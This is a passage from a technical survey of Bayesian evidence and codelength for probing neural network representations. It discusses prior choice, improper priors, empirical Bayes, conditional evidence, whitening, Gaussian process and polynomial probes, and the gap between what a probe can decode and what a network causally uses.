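| One ReLU layer | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| Two ReLU layers | 58% | 34% | 8% |

The tanh probe does no better than the linear one here. Because tanh is an odd function, reversing the signs of both $a$ and $p$ reverses the probe's output, while the disc's colour stays the same. Adding biases fixes this, but adding hidden units does not. A ReLU probe can compute the colour, but its prior gives more weight to linear functions than to the product. A second ReLU layer increases the product's variance relative to that of the linear terms, and also shifts much of the total variance towards constant functions.

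When the evidence favours a hidden layer, that result depends on which functions the layer makes probable, so a different activation function could change it.

Apollonio and colleagues list three drawbacks of independent Gaussian weights. In the infinite-width limit, the hidden units no longer represent features of the data. The network's outputs also become independent of each other, so for a probe with several classes the prior treats the class scores as unrelated, even if two classes depend on the same direction. Finally, the weights of trained networks are correlated and heavy-tailed, meaning large values are more common than under a Gaussian.

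Apollonio and colleagues study a prior that gives all the weights leaving a unit a shared random variance, much like the shared scales in Louizos and colleagues' layers. The network's outputs remain dependent in the infinite-width limit. *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks* (Carter and Sell, 2025) uses a prior whose variances shrink from the first unit in a layer to the last, so a few units stay important at any width. The units are no longer interchangeable, which reduces the number of separate peaks in the posterior. The same trained probe would have a different codelength under each of these priors.

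### Improper priors and the missing constant

The log-uniform prior, $p(w) \propto 1/|w|$, has no width to choose. It gives every order of magnitude equal mass, and a change of units does not affect it. However, it is improper, meaning that its total mass is infinite and no constant can turn it into a probability distribution.

*Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) proves that the improper log-uniform prior usually gives an improper posterior too. The prior has infinite mass around zero, so the integral that defines the evidence diverges if the labels have non-zero probability when the weight is zero, as they do for any ordinary softmax probe. The integral can also diverge at large weights, where the prior again has infinite mass. This happens in a logistic regression with one positive example, because the likelihood approaches 1 as the weight grows.

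Variational training still runs because the KL divergence between a Gaussian and this prior is a constant plus a function of the Gaussian's mean divided by its standard deviation. Only the function affects the optimisation, and the constant is undetermined. Hron and colleagues conclude that neither Bayesian inference nor description length can explain why the method prunes weights, and they interpret the method as a form of penalised maximum likelihood.

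Restricting the prior to magnitudes between a lower and an upper limit makes it proper, but the limits then become part of the prior. Hron and colleagues show that in the one-example regression, the posterior mean can approach zero, any positive number or infinity as the range between them widens, depending on how each limit changes.

The limits also affect the codelength. If the allowed magnitudes run from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{4}$, the smallest KL divergence any Gaussian can achieve is about 1.6 nats. This ignores the Gaussian's small probability outside the range, which would strictly make the divergence infinite. For a range from $10^{-38}$ to $10^{38}$, roughly that of single-precision numbers, the minimum is 3.8 nats. Louizos and colleagues' approximation sets this minimum to zero, so a pruned unit's scale adds nothing to the loss.

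The choice of prior may affect the codelengths in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Voita and Titov describe their priors as "sparsity-inducing", which fits both the log-uniform and half-Cauchy versions of Louizos and colleagues' layers. The public code by Ullrich and Louizos (2017) includes the log-uniform version, under the name "group normal-Jeffreys". Voita and Titov are therefore more likely to have used the log-uniform prior for their probes, but the code does not prove that they did.

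If they did, their figures are not the lengths of any real code, because the bits-back argument requires a prior that the sender can use to encode weights. Comparisons between tasks or layers remain meaningful, since probes of the same size have the same number of scales and the missing constants cancel. Comparisons between probe sizes are less reliable because the constants don't cancel. Going from 50 to 1,000 units in a single hidden layer adds 950 scales, which would lengthen the code by at least 2 or 5 kilobits under the two ranges above. The codelength that stayed at 82 kilobits at every width would then have risen slightly. The gap between real and control tags is several hundred kilobits at layer 1, far too large for the constant to matter.

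One advantage of the log-uniform prior for comparing layers is that stretching an activation doesn't change the KL divergence, because each activation has its own scale, which can shrink to compensate. Rotating the representation does change the codelength, because it mixes activations with different scales. With an isotropic Gaussian prior, rotation leaves the codelength unchanged, but stretching an activation changes it.

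### Is the prior a complexity metric?

The method of Immer and colleagues requires the researcher to choose a family of priors, and that choice can determine which representation appears simpler. Tuning the weight decay does remove the dependence on overall scale, because the tuned prior narrows as the activations grow. Immer and colleagues write that Pareto probing is "dependent on the choice of a complexity metric, whereas ours is not". This is true in the narrow sense that their method does not need a separate measure such as rank or memorisation accuracy.

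Consider a linear probe with Gaussian noise and 100 uncorrelated activations of equal size. In representation A, the property lies along a single activation, whose estimated weight is 30 standard errors from zero, and the other 99 estimates are exactly zero. In representation B, the property is spread evenly, so all 100 estimated weights are 3 standard errors from zero. In both representations, the best fit is 450 nats better than using no activations.

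Immer and colleagues tuned a shared prior width in their main experiments and a separate width for each weight in another. After tuning, the log evidence relative to using no activations is:

| Prior | A: one activation | B: 100 activations |
|---|---|---|
| One shared width | 290 nats | 290 nats |
| A separate width for each weight | 446 nats | 290 nats |

With one shared prior width, representations A and B have the same code length, because B is only a rotated version of A. With separate widths, A's code is 225 bits shorter. Both calculations of the evidence are correct. The shared width treats all directions alike, while separate widths favour properties that line up with individual activations. Choosing between these priors means deciding what counts as simple, as choosing a complexity metric does.

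Immer and colleagues also assume that every pair of representation and probe is equally probable beforehand. This assumption matters much less, because encoding a choice among their three architectures takes only 1.6 bits.

### Comparison with Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov complexity similarly depends on an arbitrary choice. It is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, which depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two universal languages, the complexities of a string differ by at most a constant that is the same for every string, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for the other.

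Priors obey a related rule. If $p_1(w) \geq \varepsilon\, p_2(w)$ for every $w$, then for any labels

$$-\log_2 p_1(\mathcal{D}) \;\leq\; -\log_2 p_2(\mathcal{D}) + \log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

For Gaussian priors of width 10 and width 1 over $k$ weights, $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-k}$, so the wider prior can lengthen the code by at most $3.3k$ bits. For the MLP with 32,960 weights, that limit is about 109,000 bits. Sending 10,000 three-class labels without any probe takes at most 15,850 bits, so the guarantee is useless here. No such guarantee limits how much the narrower prior can lengthen the code, because its density falls off faster than the wider prior's and no positive $\varepsilon$ works.

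The comparison with Kolmogorov complexity therefore offers little reassurance. The theorem's constant becomes negligible for complex enough strings, but the constant for priors grows with the number of weights, and probing data sets are small. Kolmogorov complexity is just as arbitrary for short strings, though. A language with a one-symbol command for a particular string makes that string as simple as possible, much as the "Sure Thing" hypothesis does for one labelling.

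A mixture of priors comes closer to a universal language. If a researcher averages the evidence equally over ten prior widths, the code is at most 3.3 bits longer than the one from the best width, however many weights the probe has. The mixture still covers only the kinds of prior the researcher includes.

### The dispute over cold posteriors

If standard Gaussian priors described neural networks badly, Bayesian predictions might suffer. Researchers have argued about this since Florian Wenzel and colleagues published *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* in 2020. They sampled weights from

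$$p_T(w) \propto \big(p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

which is the true posterior at a temperature $T$ of 1 and a cold posterior at lower temperatures. Their image and text classifiers predicted markedly better when the posterior was cold. The prior was one of the suspects. When they drew random weights for the image classifier from a standard Gaussian, the resulting functions tended to put most images in the same few classes.

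Cooling the posterior changes both the likelihood and the prior. At $T = 0.1$, every label counts ten times, and a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1 narrows to 0.32. So if a cold posterior predicts better, we can't tell from that alone whether the original likelihood or the original prior was the problem.

Later work found several causes of the cold posterior effect. Laurence Aitchison argued in 2021 that benchmark data sets contain mostly images whose labels people agreed on, so each label carries more information than the usual likelihood assumes. Izmailov and colleagues found that most of the effect disappeared without data augmentation. Noci and colleagues (2021) reported that curated labels, augmentation and a poor prior could each produce the effect separately. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin and colleagues found that heavy-tailed priors reduced the effect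 in fully connected networks. In convolutional networks, priors with correlated weights improved predictions at every temperature, so the advantage of cooling remained.

MLP probes are fully connected and rarely trained with augmentation, so the heavy-tailed result and the point about curated labels seem the most relevant to them. The dispute gives some reason to doubt the standard Gaussian prior, but does not show that it is bad for prediction in general.

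Even if those arguments fully justify Gaussian priors, they do not settle how to measure complexity. In the one-weight example, prior widths of $t = 1$ and $t = 100$ give practically identical predictions, but the evidence differs by a factor of 95. Comparing the trained probes' predictions alone therefore cannot show which width gives the right penalty. Kass and Raftery consider it important and feasible to check how sensitive conclusions are to the prior. For a probe, this means at least reporting the codelength at several prior widths and stating the scale of the activations.

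## Attempts to choose or learn a better prior

Researchers have tried several ways to make the evidence depend less on an arbitrary prior. Some researchers tune the prior using the labels, or leave out the predictions that depend on it most. Others derive the prior from the covariance of the activations, or define it over functions instead of weights. All of these methods still require choices, but some are easier to defend than simply picking a width for the prior over the weights.

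### Tuning the prior on the same labels

Empirical Bayes tunes the prior by maximising the evidence. In the one-weight example, this gives a width of $t = 0.28$ and raises the evidence ratio to 18.2. That ratio is correct if the researcher chose the width beforehand, but if they found it by searching, the ratio should include a penalty for the search, which the formula omits.

A fair penalty for searching over a few candidate widths is easy to calculate. Suppose the researcher considers widths of 0.3, 1, 10 and 100 and gives each the same prior probability. The evidence ratio is then the average of the four ratios, 6.9. The penalty is the difference between the log of the highest ratio and the log of this average. It is 0.96 nats here and can never exceed $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats, with four equally weighted widths.

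The missing charge becomes serious when the prior has many settings. Take a linear probe with Gaussian noise and 1,000 uncorrelated activations that have nothing to do with the labels. If every weight has its own width, tuning switches off each weight whose estimate lies within one standard error of zero. An estimate $z$ standard errors from zero, with $|z|$ above 1, raises the log evidence by

$$\frac{z^2-1}{2} - \ln|z|$$

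which is always positive. For pure noise the average gain is 0.12 nats per weight, so the tuned evidence favours the 1,000 useless activations by about 120 nats. With one shared width, the same search gains only about 0.25 nats on average. Tuning one weight decay per layer is therefore nearly harmless, while tuning one per weight can manufacture evidence for a probe that has learned nothing.

Lotfi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit a model's expected loss on new data in terms of its training loss and its divergence from the prior. For the bound to hold for $k$ priors at once, $\ln k$ must be added to the divergence. Gradient-based tuning searches a continuum of priors, so the bound no longer holds. This matters little for a single width, because a grid of ten values covers the useful range and adds only 2.3 nats, but using the same grid for each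 of 1,000 separate widths would add 2,300 nats.

### Tuning the prior's mean

Empirical Bayes fails most clearly when it can move the centre of the prior. Lotfi and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process whose mean function was a small MLP, and trained the MLP by maximising the evidence. The mean followed the training points closely, and the predictions elsewhere were poor and overconfident. The formula for the evidence shows why:

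$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(y-m)^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}(y-m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(K+\sigma_n^2 I) + \text{const}$$

Here $m$ contains the mean function's values at the training points, $K$ contains the prior covariances of the function values at those points, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise variance. The second term is the complexity penalty. It does not contain $m$, so the MLP can improve the fit without increasing this penalty, and gradient descent moves towards MacKay's "Sure Thing" hypothesis.

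MacKay advised researchers to look for new model structures when evidence and generalisation correlate poorly. Lotfi and colleagues reply that this could easily lead to overfitting, because a wider search is more likely to find a prior that happens to match the labels.

Researchers agree less about deep kernels, which pass the inputs through a neural network before a Gaussian process compares them. Training then sets every network weight to maximise the evidence. In 2021 Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk argued that this can overfit. They pointed out that if the kernel has an adjustable amplitude, the fit term equals $-N/2$ at the best amplitude, whatever the other settings. Tuning would then improve the evidence mainly by shrinking the determinant, which it can do by making the data points more similar under the kernel.

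Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, dispute the explanation. They point out that the best amplitude depends on how well the kernel fits the labels, so the supposed complexity term also depends on fit. They add that the same argument would apply to simple kernels, which in practice do not learn to treat all points as alike. Their reply refutes the claim that fit drops out, but it doesn't show that deep kernels resist overfitting, and they accept that maximising the evidence can overfit because it ignores uncertainty about the settings.

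Tuning the prior to maximise the evidence can also cause underfitting. Lotfi and colleagues describe a case in which the weights that generalise best are large, while some smaller weights fit moderately well. A prior wide enough to include the large weights also includes many that fit terribly, so a narrower prior has higher evidence. They also generated 100 data sets from a Gaussian process with a length-scale of 4, where a longer length-scale means smoother functions. Maximising the evidence consistently overestimated the length-scale, particularly with fewer than 20 points.

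The same thing happens to weak features in a probe. If the true weight in the one-weight example is 0.1, its estimate from 100 labels is within one standard error of zero 48 per cent of the time, and tuning then wrongly removes it. With 1,000 labels, this happens 1.5 per cent of the time.

### Dropping the earliest predictions

The prior matters most for the first few labels, before the probe has learned anything. The conditional evidence leaves these out. If $c$ is the number of labels set aside, it is

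$$\log p(y_{c+1:n} \mid y_{1:c}) = \sum_{i=c+1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid h_i,\, y_{1:i-1},\, h_{1:i-1})$$

This is the ordinary evidence for the later labels, with the posterior from the first $c$ labels as the prior. It is also easier to estimate by sampling, because weights drawn from that posterior usually predict the remaining labels reasonably well.

In the one-weight example, suppose that each half of the 100 labels gives the same estimate of 0.3. The log evidence ratios, in nats, are then:

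| Prior width $t$ | All 100 labels | Last 50, given the first 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.90 | 1.91 |
| 1 | 2.15 | 1.91 |
| 10 | −0.11 | 1.90 |
| 100 | −2.41 | 1.90 |

The dependence on the prior has almost disappeared. It would disappear even for a flat prior of infinite width, which is why Berger and Pericchi used a similar method in 1996 to compare hypotheses with improper priors. Conditioning does not make the log-uniform prior usable, though, because its posterior is usually improper too.

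Lotfi and colleagues developed the conditional evidence to predict generalisation. In one experiment they drew 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves up to the ninth order, with smaller coefficients at higher orders. They compared models of order three and order nine, each with a standard Gaussian prior on every coefficient. The ninth-order model fitted the true function much better, but its log evidence was only 28.9, compared with 53.8 for the third-order model. Conditional on 85 points, the log evidence was higher for the ninth-order model, at 28.9 compared with 11.45. The full evidence would have remained higher for the third-order model until there were 297 points.

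They also gave the ninth-order model a prior whose width shrank with the order of each term, as the true coefficients did. That model predicted well from the start and had high evidence without conditioning. The earlier evidence was misleading because the prior was bad, and conditioning had only hidden the problem.

Lotfi and colleagues ranked 25 image-classification architectures by their Laplace evidence. With a narrow prior, the ranking correlated positively with test accuracy. As they widened the prior, the correlation became increasingly negative, even though the accuracies barely changed. The conditional evidence correlated positively with test accuracy at every prior width. Tuning deep kernels with it also worked better than using the full evidence when training examples were scarce. Maximising the conditional evidence can still lead to overfitting, because it involves fitting the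 labels being scored.

### Criticism and a correction

*Bayesian Model Selection* (Kirsch, 2023) points out that Occam's razor is ambiguous when there is more than one data point. One can add up the model's surprise at each point as it learns, or measure its surprise at a fixed stage of learning. *On Bayesian Model Selection* (ICLR Blogposts) uses this distinction to criticize the conditional evidence, which measures continued learning because it keeps updating the posterior as it moves through the held-out labels. Most people instead train a model once and then use it, and the article argues that cross-validation is often more reliable for that purpose.

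The article tests the criteria on a linear regression with 64 features, using three misspecified models whose priors conflict with the data. The full evidence did not identify the best model. The conditional evidence, computed after setting aside half of the available data, identified it only after the models had used 400 of the 500 training points.

The comparison of architectures also contained an error. To estimate conditional evidence, one multiplies each sampled network's probabilities for all the held-out labels, then averages these products over the samples. The original code instead averaged the samples' predictions for each label separately and added the logarithms, which gives an ordinary validation loss. Lotfi and colleagues fixed this in the second version of their paper. Their reply, reprinted in the ICLR Blogposts article, says that the error affected one panel of one figure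 and that the corrected results were qualitatively the same. They add that they never meant the conditional evidence to replace cross-validation.

The estimates remain in doubt even after the correction. In the ICLR Blogposts article, the conditional evidence for convolutional networks was nearly equal to the validation loss of a single trained network. Either those networks had little left to learn, or the Laplace samples did not capture how one label should change the prediction of the next. The exact experiments, such as the one with sine waves, do not have this problem.

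A more basic drawback of the conditional evidence, as a measure of a probe's complexity, is that it no longer gives the number of bits the probe had to learn. In the table above, the second half of the labels improves the fit by 2.25 nats and the penalty is only $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2$, or 0.35 nats. Every other well-determined weight would add the same 0.35 nats, however precisely the labels had to set it. In large samples the penalty is roughly $\lambda \ln(n/c)$, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. The conditional evidence therefore reduces complexity to an effective count of weights, which may be useful, multiplied by a factor that depends on where the researcher splits the data.

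### Whitening and the g-prior

Whitening removes the codelength's dependence on the units and coordinates of the activations. The researcher centres the activations, computes their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and multiplies each vector by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. All directions then have variance 1 and no two activations are correlated. For a linear probe, an isotropic prior on the whitened activations is the same as the prior

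$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; t^2\, \Sigma^{-1})$$

on the original ones. The statistician Arnold Zellner proposed a prior of this form in 1986, and it is known as the g-prior.

Multiplying the representation $h$ by an invertible matrix $A$ changes its covariance from $\Sigma$ to $A\Sigma A^\top$. The prior on the weights changes to match, so the prior over functions and the evidence stay the same. The covariance depends only on the representations, which the sender and receiver already share. Unlike empirical Bayes, whitening does not use the labels, so the codelength remains valid without extra bits to encode the prior.

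Under the g-prior, two linear functions are equally simple if their outputs have the same variance over the data set. Suppose the useful activation in the one-weight example has a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 1, so that its estimated weight is 30. Under a standard Gaussian prior, the net gain from including the activation falls from 2.15 nats to 0.04, because a weight of 30 is very improbable. Under the g-prior with $t = 1$, the gain stays at 2.15 nats. A property that lies along one direction is then no more complex than a property that lies along another direction with 10,000 times the variance.

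This indifference has a drastic consequence for linear probes with Gaussian noise of variance 1. Let $F$ be the improvement in the best fit, in nats, from using all $k$ activations. The log evidence relative to using none is

$$F\,\frac{nt^2}{1+nt^2} - \frac{k}{2}\ln\!\left(1+nt^2\right)$$

The representation enters only through $F$ and $k$, so two layers of the same width rank exactly as they would by the training loss of an unregularised linear probe. Whitening removes the arbitrary part of the geometry, but it also removes any other information the geometry might have contained about how prominent a property is.

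MLP probes keep more of their discriminating power. Any two whitened versions of a representation differ only by a rotation, which does not affect an isotropic prior on the first layer, so the evidence still does not depend on the choice of linear coordinates. But the prior now makes some functions of the whitened activations more probable than others, and the score no longer depends only on the best fit.

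Whitening also needs a well-estimated covariance. With fewer examples than activations, $\Sigma$ has no inverse. Even with more examples, whitening can stretch directions that contain only numerical noise. The usual remedies are to drop the weakest directions or to add a small constant to every variance, but both bring back some dependence on the units.

### Gaussian process probes

It is easier to choose a prior for a probe's predictions than for its weights. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) puts the prior on the predictions. Let $g(h)$ be the probability that the probe assigns to a positive label for the representation $h$. For every $h$, the prior on $g(h)$ is $\mathrm{Beta}(\epsilon, \epsilon)$. If $\epsilon$ is below 1, probabilities near 0 or 1 are the most likely, which suits a concept with clear boundaries. If $\epsilon$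 is 1, all probabilities are equally likely, and if it is larger, they cluster around one half.

A kernel then determines how much a label for one representation affects the prediction for another. Wang and colleagues use the cosine of the angle between the two vectors after adding a constant 1 to each:

$$k(h,h') = v\,\frac{h\cdot h' + 1}{\sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2+1}\,\sqrt{\lVert h'\rVert^2+1}}, \qquad v = \ln\!\left(1+\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)$$

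The log-odds are the difference between the outputs of two Gaussian processes with this kernel. The method treats each label as a noisy measurement of both processes, so the posterior has a closed form.

Despite the name, these are linear probes. The cosine kernel is equivalent to a Gaussian prior over the weights of a linear function of the normalised activations, so every classifier drawn from it separates the classes with a flat boundary. Such a classifier could not compute the colour of an Othello disc from the disc's owner and the player to move. Because the activations are normalised, their overall scale has almost no effect on the result, but rescaling one activation still changes it. Substituting the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network would make the probe non-linear, and the prior would then favour the same functions as that network.

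The posterior provides three quantities for each new input. The judged probability is the average of $g(h)$. "Episteme" is the negative entropy of the distribution of $g(h)$, so it is high when the training data leave little uncertainty about the probability. "Alea" is the average entropy of the label once $g(h)$ is known, and is high for fuzzy concepts. The probe gave a judged probability of 57 per cent that an olive is a fruit, a question on which people disagree, with an episteme of 2.3. It gave a judged probability of 91 per cent that an olive on a tree is a "blicket", a made-up word introduced with a picture of an olive in a martini glass, but with an episteme of only 0.49.

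Wang and colleagues tested the method on networks trained to classify images of coloured shapes. It was about as accurate as ordinary linear probes and needed as few as ten labelled examples for the colour concepts. When they flipped half the positive labels at random, its estimated probabilities centred on one half once it had enough examples. An ensemble of 100 linear probes, each trained on a resampled data set, gave extreme probabilities from eight examples onwards. The method also detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the best alternatives, though these inputs were images of random noise, which are easy to detect.

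These measures describe uncertainty about a prediction, not the complexity of the probe. The closed-form evidence is the probability of the substitute measurements rather than the labels, so it would not give a codelength for the labels. A researcher can still obtain a valid codelength by using the judged probability to predict each label from the earlier ones and adding up the losses.

### Weight priors that match a chosen kernel

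Some recent methods keep the neural network but choose its prior so that random networks behave like draws from a given Gaussian process. This means changing the activation function or the distribution of the weights.

Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, learn both the weight variances and the shape of the activation function. They draw 512 functions from the network's prior and 512 from the target process, measure the distance between the two sets on a sample of inputs, and reduce it by gradient descent. Learning the activation function alone was generally not enough to match the target, but learning it together with the variances gave a much better match. A network with one wide hidden layer did as well as or better than an earlier method that used deep networks with complicated priors. Their main comparison of activation functions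 used inputs with one and 16 dimensions, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands in a typical representation.

Alberts and Bilionis (2026), in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, leave the architecture alone and put the density

$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j} \frac{\langle f_w, \phi_j\rangle^2}{\lambda_j}\right)$$

on the weights. Here $f_w$ is the function the network computes, and $\phi_j$ and $\lambda_j$ are the eigenfunctions and eigenvalues of the target kernel. A setting of the weights is improbable if its function contains a large amount of a pattern to which the kernel gives little variance. The computation grows linearly with the number of weights, whereas an earlier method, the ridgelet prior, grows with the cube of the layer width.

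Computing the evidence requires the normalizing constant that the proportionality sign leaves out, although sampling does not. With ReLU units this constant would be infinite, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes neither the function nor its density. The prior would then be improper, with the same consequences for codelengths as the log-uniform prior.

For most probing data sets, a researcher who already has a kernel in mind could use a Gaussian process directly instead of training a network to match it. Alberts and Bilionis state that the computation for a basic Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points. For 10,000 labels that is about a trillion operations, which take less than a second on a fast processor. A matched network becomes attractive at the scale of Voita and Titov's 950,028 labels, where the same calculation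 would take about a day and several terabytes of memory. With either method, the researcher still has to choose the kernel, which determines which functions count as simple.

### Polynomial probes from a symmetry argument

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) try to derive the right family of probes from first principles. Suppose two language models produce identical scores for every possible next token. If their final hidden states span the whole space and their output matrices have full rank, an invertible linear map converts one model's final states into the other's. Allowing biases adds a constant shift, which makes the map affine. They conclude that a family of probes should contain the same functions before and after any such change of coordinates.

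Their theorem concerns families of probes that are finite-dimensional linear spaces, so adding two probes or multiplying one by a constant gives another probe in the family. If such a space of continuous functions is unchanged by every invertible affine map, it contains either only the zero function or exactly the polynomials up to some degree $\ell$. Linear probes with a bias are the case $\ell = 1$.

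The theorem excludes MLP probes with ten hidden units and biases only because it requires the family to be a linear space, and the sum of two such probes generally needs 20 units. The family of these probes is also unchanged by affine maps, because the first layer can absorb the map. The theorem therefore gives a reason to consider polynomials but no reason to think that MLP probes depend on coordinates in a way polynomials do not.

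Degree-2 probes can compute products, as the Othello probe had to. Lee and Kondor embedded two binary features in 64 dimensions and tested whether probes could tell if the features were equal. A linear probe performed at chance, and a quadratic probe was always right. A full quadratic probe on 768 activations has 296,065 coefficients, so they also used a rank-1 version, the product of two linear functions plus linear terms. Changing coordinates preserves the rank but would destroy a pattern of zero coefficients.

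They applied this to agreement in number between a subject and a verb. For each of the two words, 30 linear probes produced scores from the hidden states of a Pythia model, and a further probe predicted agreement from the 60 scores. The figures are AUROC:

| Pythia model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| 160 million | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
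| 410 million | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The rank-1 probe scores 16.8 to 20.0 points higher than the linear one. But agreement is by construction the product of the two words' number features, and Lee and Kondor took the subject and verb of each pair from different sentences to avoid a confound, so the language model never processed the two words together and cannot have computed whether they agree. The gain shows that the probe can multiply two features that the model represents separately, which is exactly the ability a complexity measure should penalize.

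The table also shows why a family of probes does not by itself define a prior. Every rank-1 quadratic is also a full quadratic, yet the full quadratic probe did worse because it fitted the training data almost perfectly and generalised less well. The family specifies which functions are possible, but computing the evidence also requires a prior distribution over them. With 512 standardised activations and a standard Gaussian prior on every coefficient, the quadratic terms account for over 99 per cent of the prior variance, because there are 131,328 of them and only 512 linear terms. Shrinking the prior width of the quadratic coefficients makes the same family nearly equivalent to a linear probe.

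Symmetry cannot determine the missing prior. Doubling all the activations changes the effect of any proper prior on the weights, unless the prior is concentrated entirely on zero. Whitening restores the symmetry, but it makes the prior depend on the inputs, and one still has to choose how to divide the prior variance between degrees. Lee and Kondor also note that their exact argument applies to the final layer, and that middle layers may have different symmetries.

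### Varying the prior and reporting the result

Since none of these methods identifies a single correct prior, a probing study should show how its conclusions change across several defensible ones. The prior's width is the most important setting to vary. Linear probes and MLPs are easiest to compare if the researcher states this width in terms of the output, for example as the standard deviation of the log-odds before training, and uses the same value for every architecture. At a standard deviation of 1, a typical probe drawn from the prior gives one of two classes a probability of about 73 per cent, and at 10 the probability is almost 100 per cent.

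The study should also vary the coordinates, for example by comparing raw, standardised and whitened activations, and for MLPs it should vary the activation function. Trying a heavy-tailed prior as well as the Gaussian would test whether the result depends on expecting all weights to be of similar size. If the researcher uses the labels to tune any setting, the study should report how many settings there were to choose from and whether the codelength includes the bits needed to encode the choice.

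Five widths, three coordinate systems and two types of prior make 30 combinations. Averaging the evidence over all 30 gives a valid codelength at most 4.9 bits longer than the shortest of the 30, a negligible difference when the codelength is thousands of bits. The study can report this codelength as its main result and list the 30 individual codelengths to show how much the result depends on these choices. Reporting only the shortest would repeat the mistake of empirical Bayes on a small scale, because it would omit the bits needed to specify which combination was chosen.

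When comparing two probes, the most informative number is often the prior width at which the preference changes. In the one-weight example, the evidence favours including the weight at every width below 9.0, so only someone who expected very large weights would leave it out. A comparison between whole probes can be far more sensitive to the prior width. Suppose an MLP's code is 500 bits shorter than a linear probe's, and the MLP has 1,000 more well-determined weights. If the priors are already wide, making them 41 per cent wider removes the MLP's advantage. Nobody can justify a prior width that precisely, so the study should report that the evidence does not show whether the hidden layer is worthwhile.

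## What a Bayesian probe score says about the network

A short codelength means that a probe with a stated prior can learn a property from the representation using little information from the labels. It is tempting to conclude that the network relies on the property, but that confuses three separate questions:

- Can some probe predict the labels from the representation?
- Can a probe predict them simply, under a stated prior?
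- Does the network use the property to produce its output?

The evidence helps answer only the question about simplicity. If the code is much shorter than the one without a probe, the labels are predictable. They may also be predictable when the code is long, because another prior might give a shorter one. The evidence cannot show whether the network uses the property, because the evidence depends only on the representations, the labels and the prior, and not on the later layers. Suppose someone adds an activation to a layer, sets it equal to the label for every input, and gives it zero weight in everything that follows. The codelength falls to a small fraction of what it was, but the network's output stays the same.

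In Othello-GPT, a flexible probe can predict a disc's colour, and how simply it can do so depends on the prior. Li and colleagues' interventions suggest that the network uses information about the discs. But changing a disc from black to white also changes whose disc it is, so these interventions do not show whether the network uses colour or ownership.

### The prior and the later layers

A probe's prior need not match what the network's later layers compute easily. Llama models, for example, have gated hidden units, which multiply one linear function of the activations by another after passing the second through the smooth function $s(x) = x/(1+e^{-x})$. Since $s(x) - s(-x) = x$, two such units can multiply any two features exactly:

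$$ab = a\,s(b) - a\,s(-b)$$

A ReLU probe can compute the product of two features exactly with two units if both features are $+1$ or $-1$, as in the Othello example. If the features vary continuously, it can only approximate the product, and a closer approximation takes more units. A prior over ReLU probes can therefore make a property look complex even when the network's next layer could compute it with two units.

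Codelength also includes the bits needed to learn the right function from the labels, whereas the later layers already have their weights. A probe may need thousands of labels to learn a function that the next layer already computes, and only ten to learn one that no later layer computes.

### Testing whether the network uses a property

To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes. The results often disagree with the probes. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe on the image-and-text model Chameleon-7B was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers, while interventions along a related direction had their largest effect at layer 5. Codelength might have distinguished these layers, but it would have ranked them by how easily a probe learns the property,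 and layer 5 might not have ranked first.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared linear probes with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the network into another. They fine-tuned a vision transformer to count up to ten shapes in an image. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the vectors at the shapes' locations with over 90 per cent accuracy, but patching those vectors had no effect on the prediction. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count only weakly, yet patching one shape's vector from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the prediction from one to two. They found similar patterns in 20 pairs of images.

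This result is less certain for the middle layers. The probes there may have been inaccurate only because they had too few labels, since the data set had 750 training images and each vector had 768 activations. A shortage of labels would not explain the accurate probes in the final layers, which show that information can be easy to read from a vector that no longer affects the answer.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a linear probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B when the model had been told to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked these features twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

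Removing features that ranked high by both probe weight and sensitivity changed 13 to 27 per cent of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random ones changed 1 per cent. Part of this gap is expected, because the sensitivity ranking selects features that affect the answer. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2 per cent for shared features and 8.5 per cent for probe-only ones. The small overlap between the rankings is stronger evidence that a probe's weights are a poor guide to what the model uses.

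### Refitting the probe after an ablation

A common way to test whether a network uses a property is to delete the probe's direction from the activations and measure the drop in the network's accuracy. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that the activations usually still encode the property after this deletion. Suppose a layer stores a binary property $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that coordinate disables the probe, but a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. The network fails at its task if its later layers read the first copy and is unaffected if they read the second. Neither outcome shows whether the network needs $y$, because the layer still contains $y$ in both cases.

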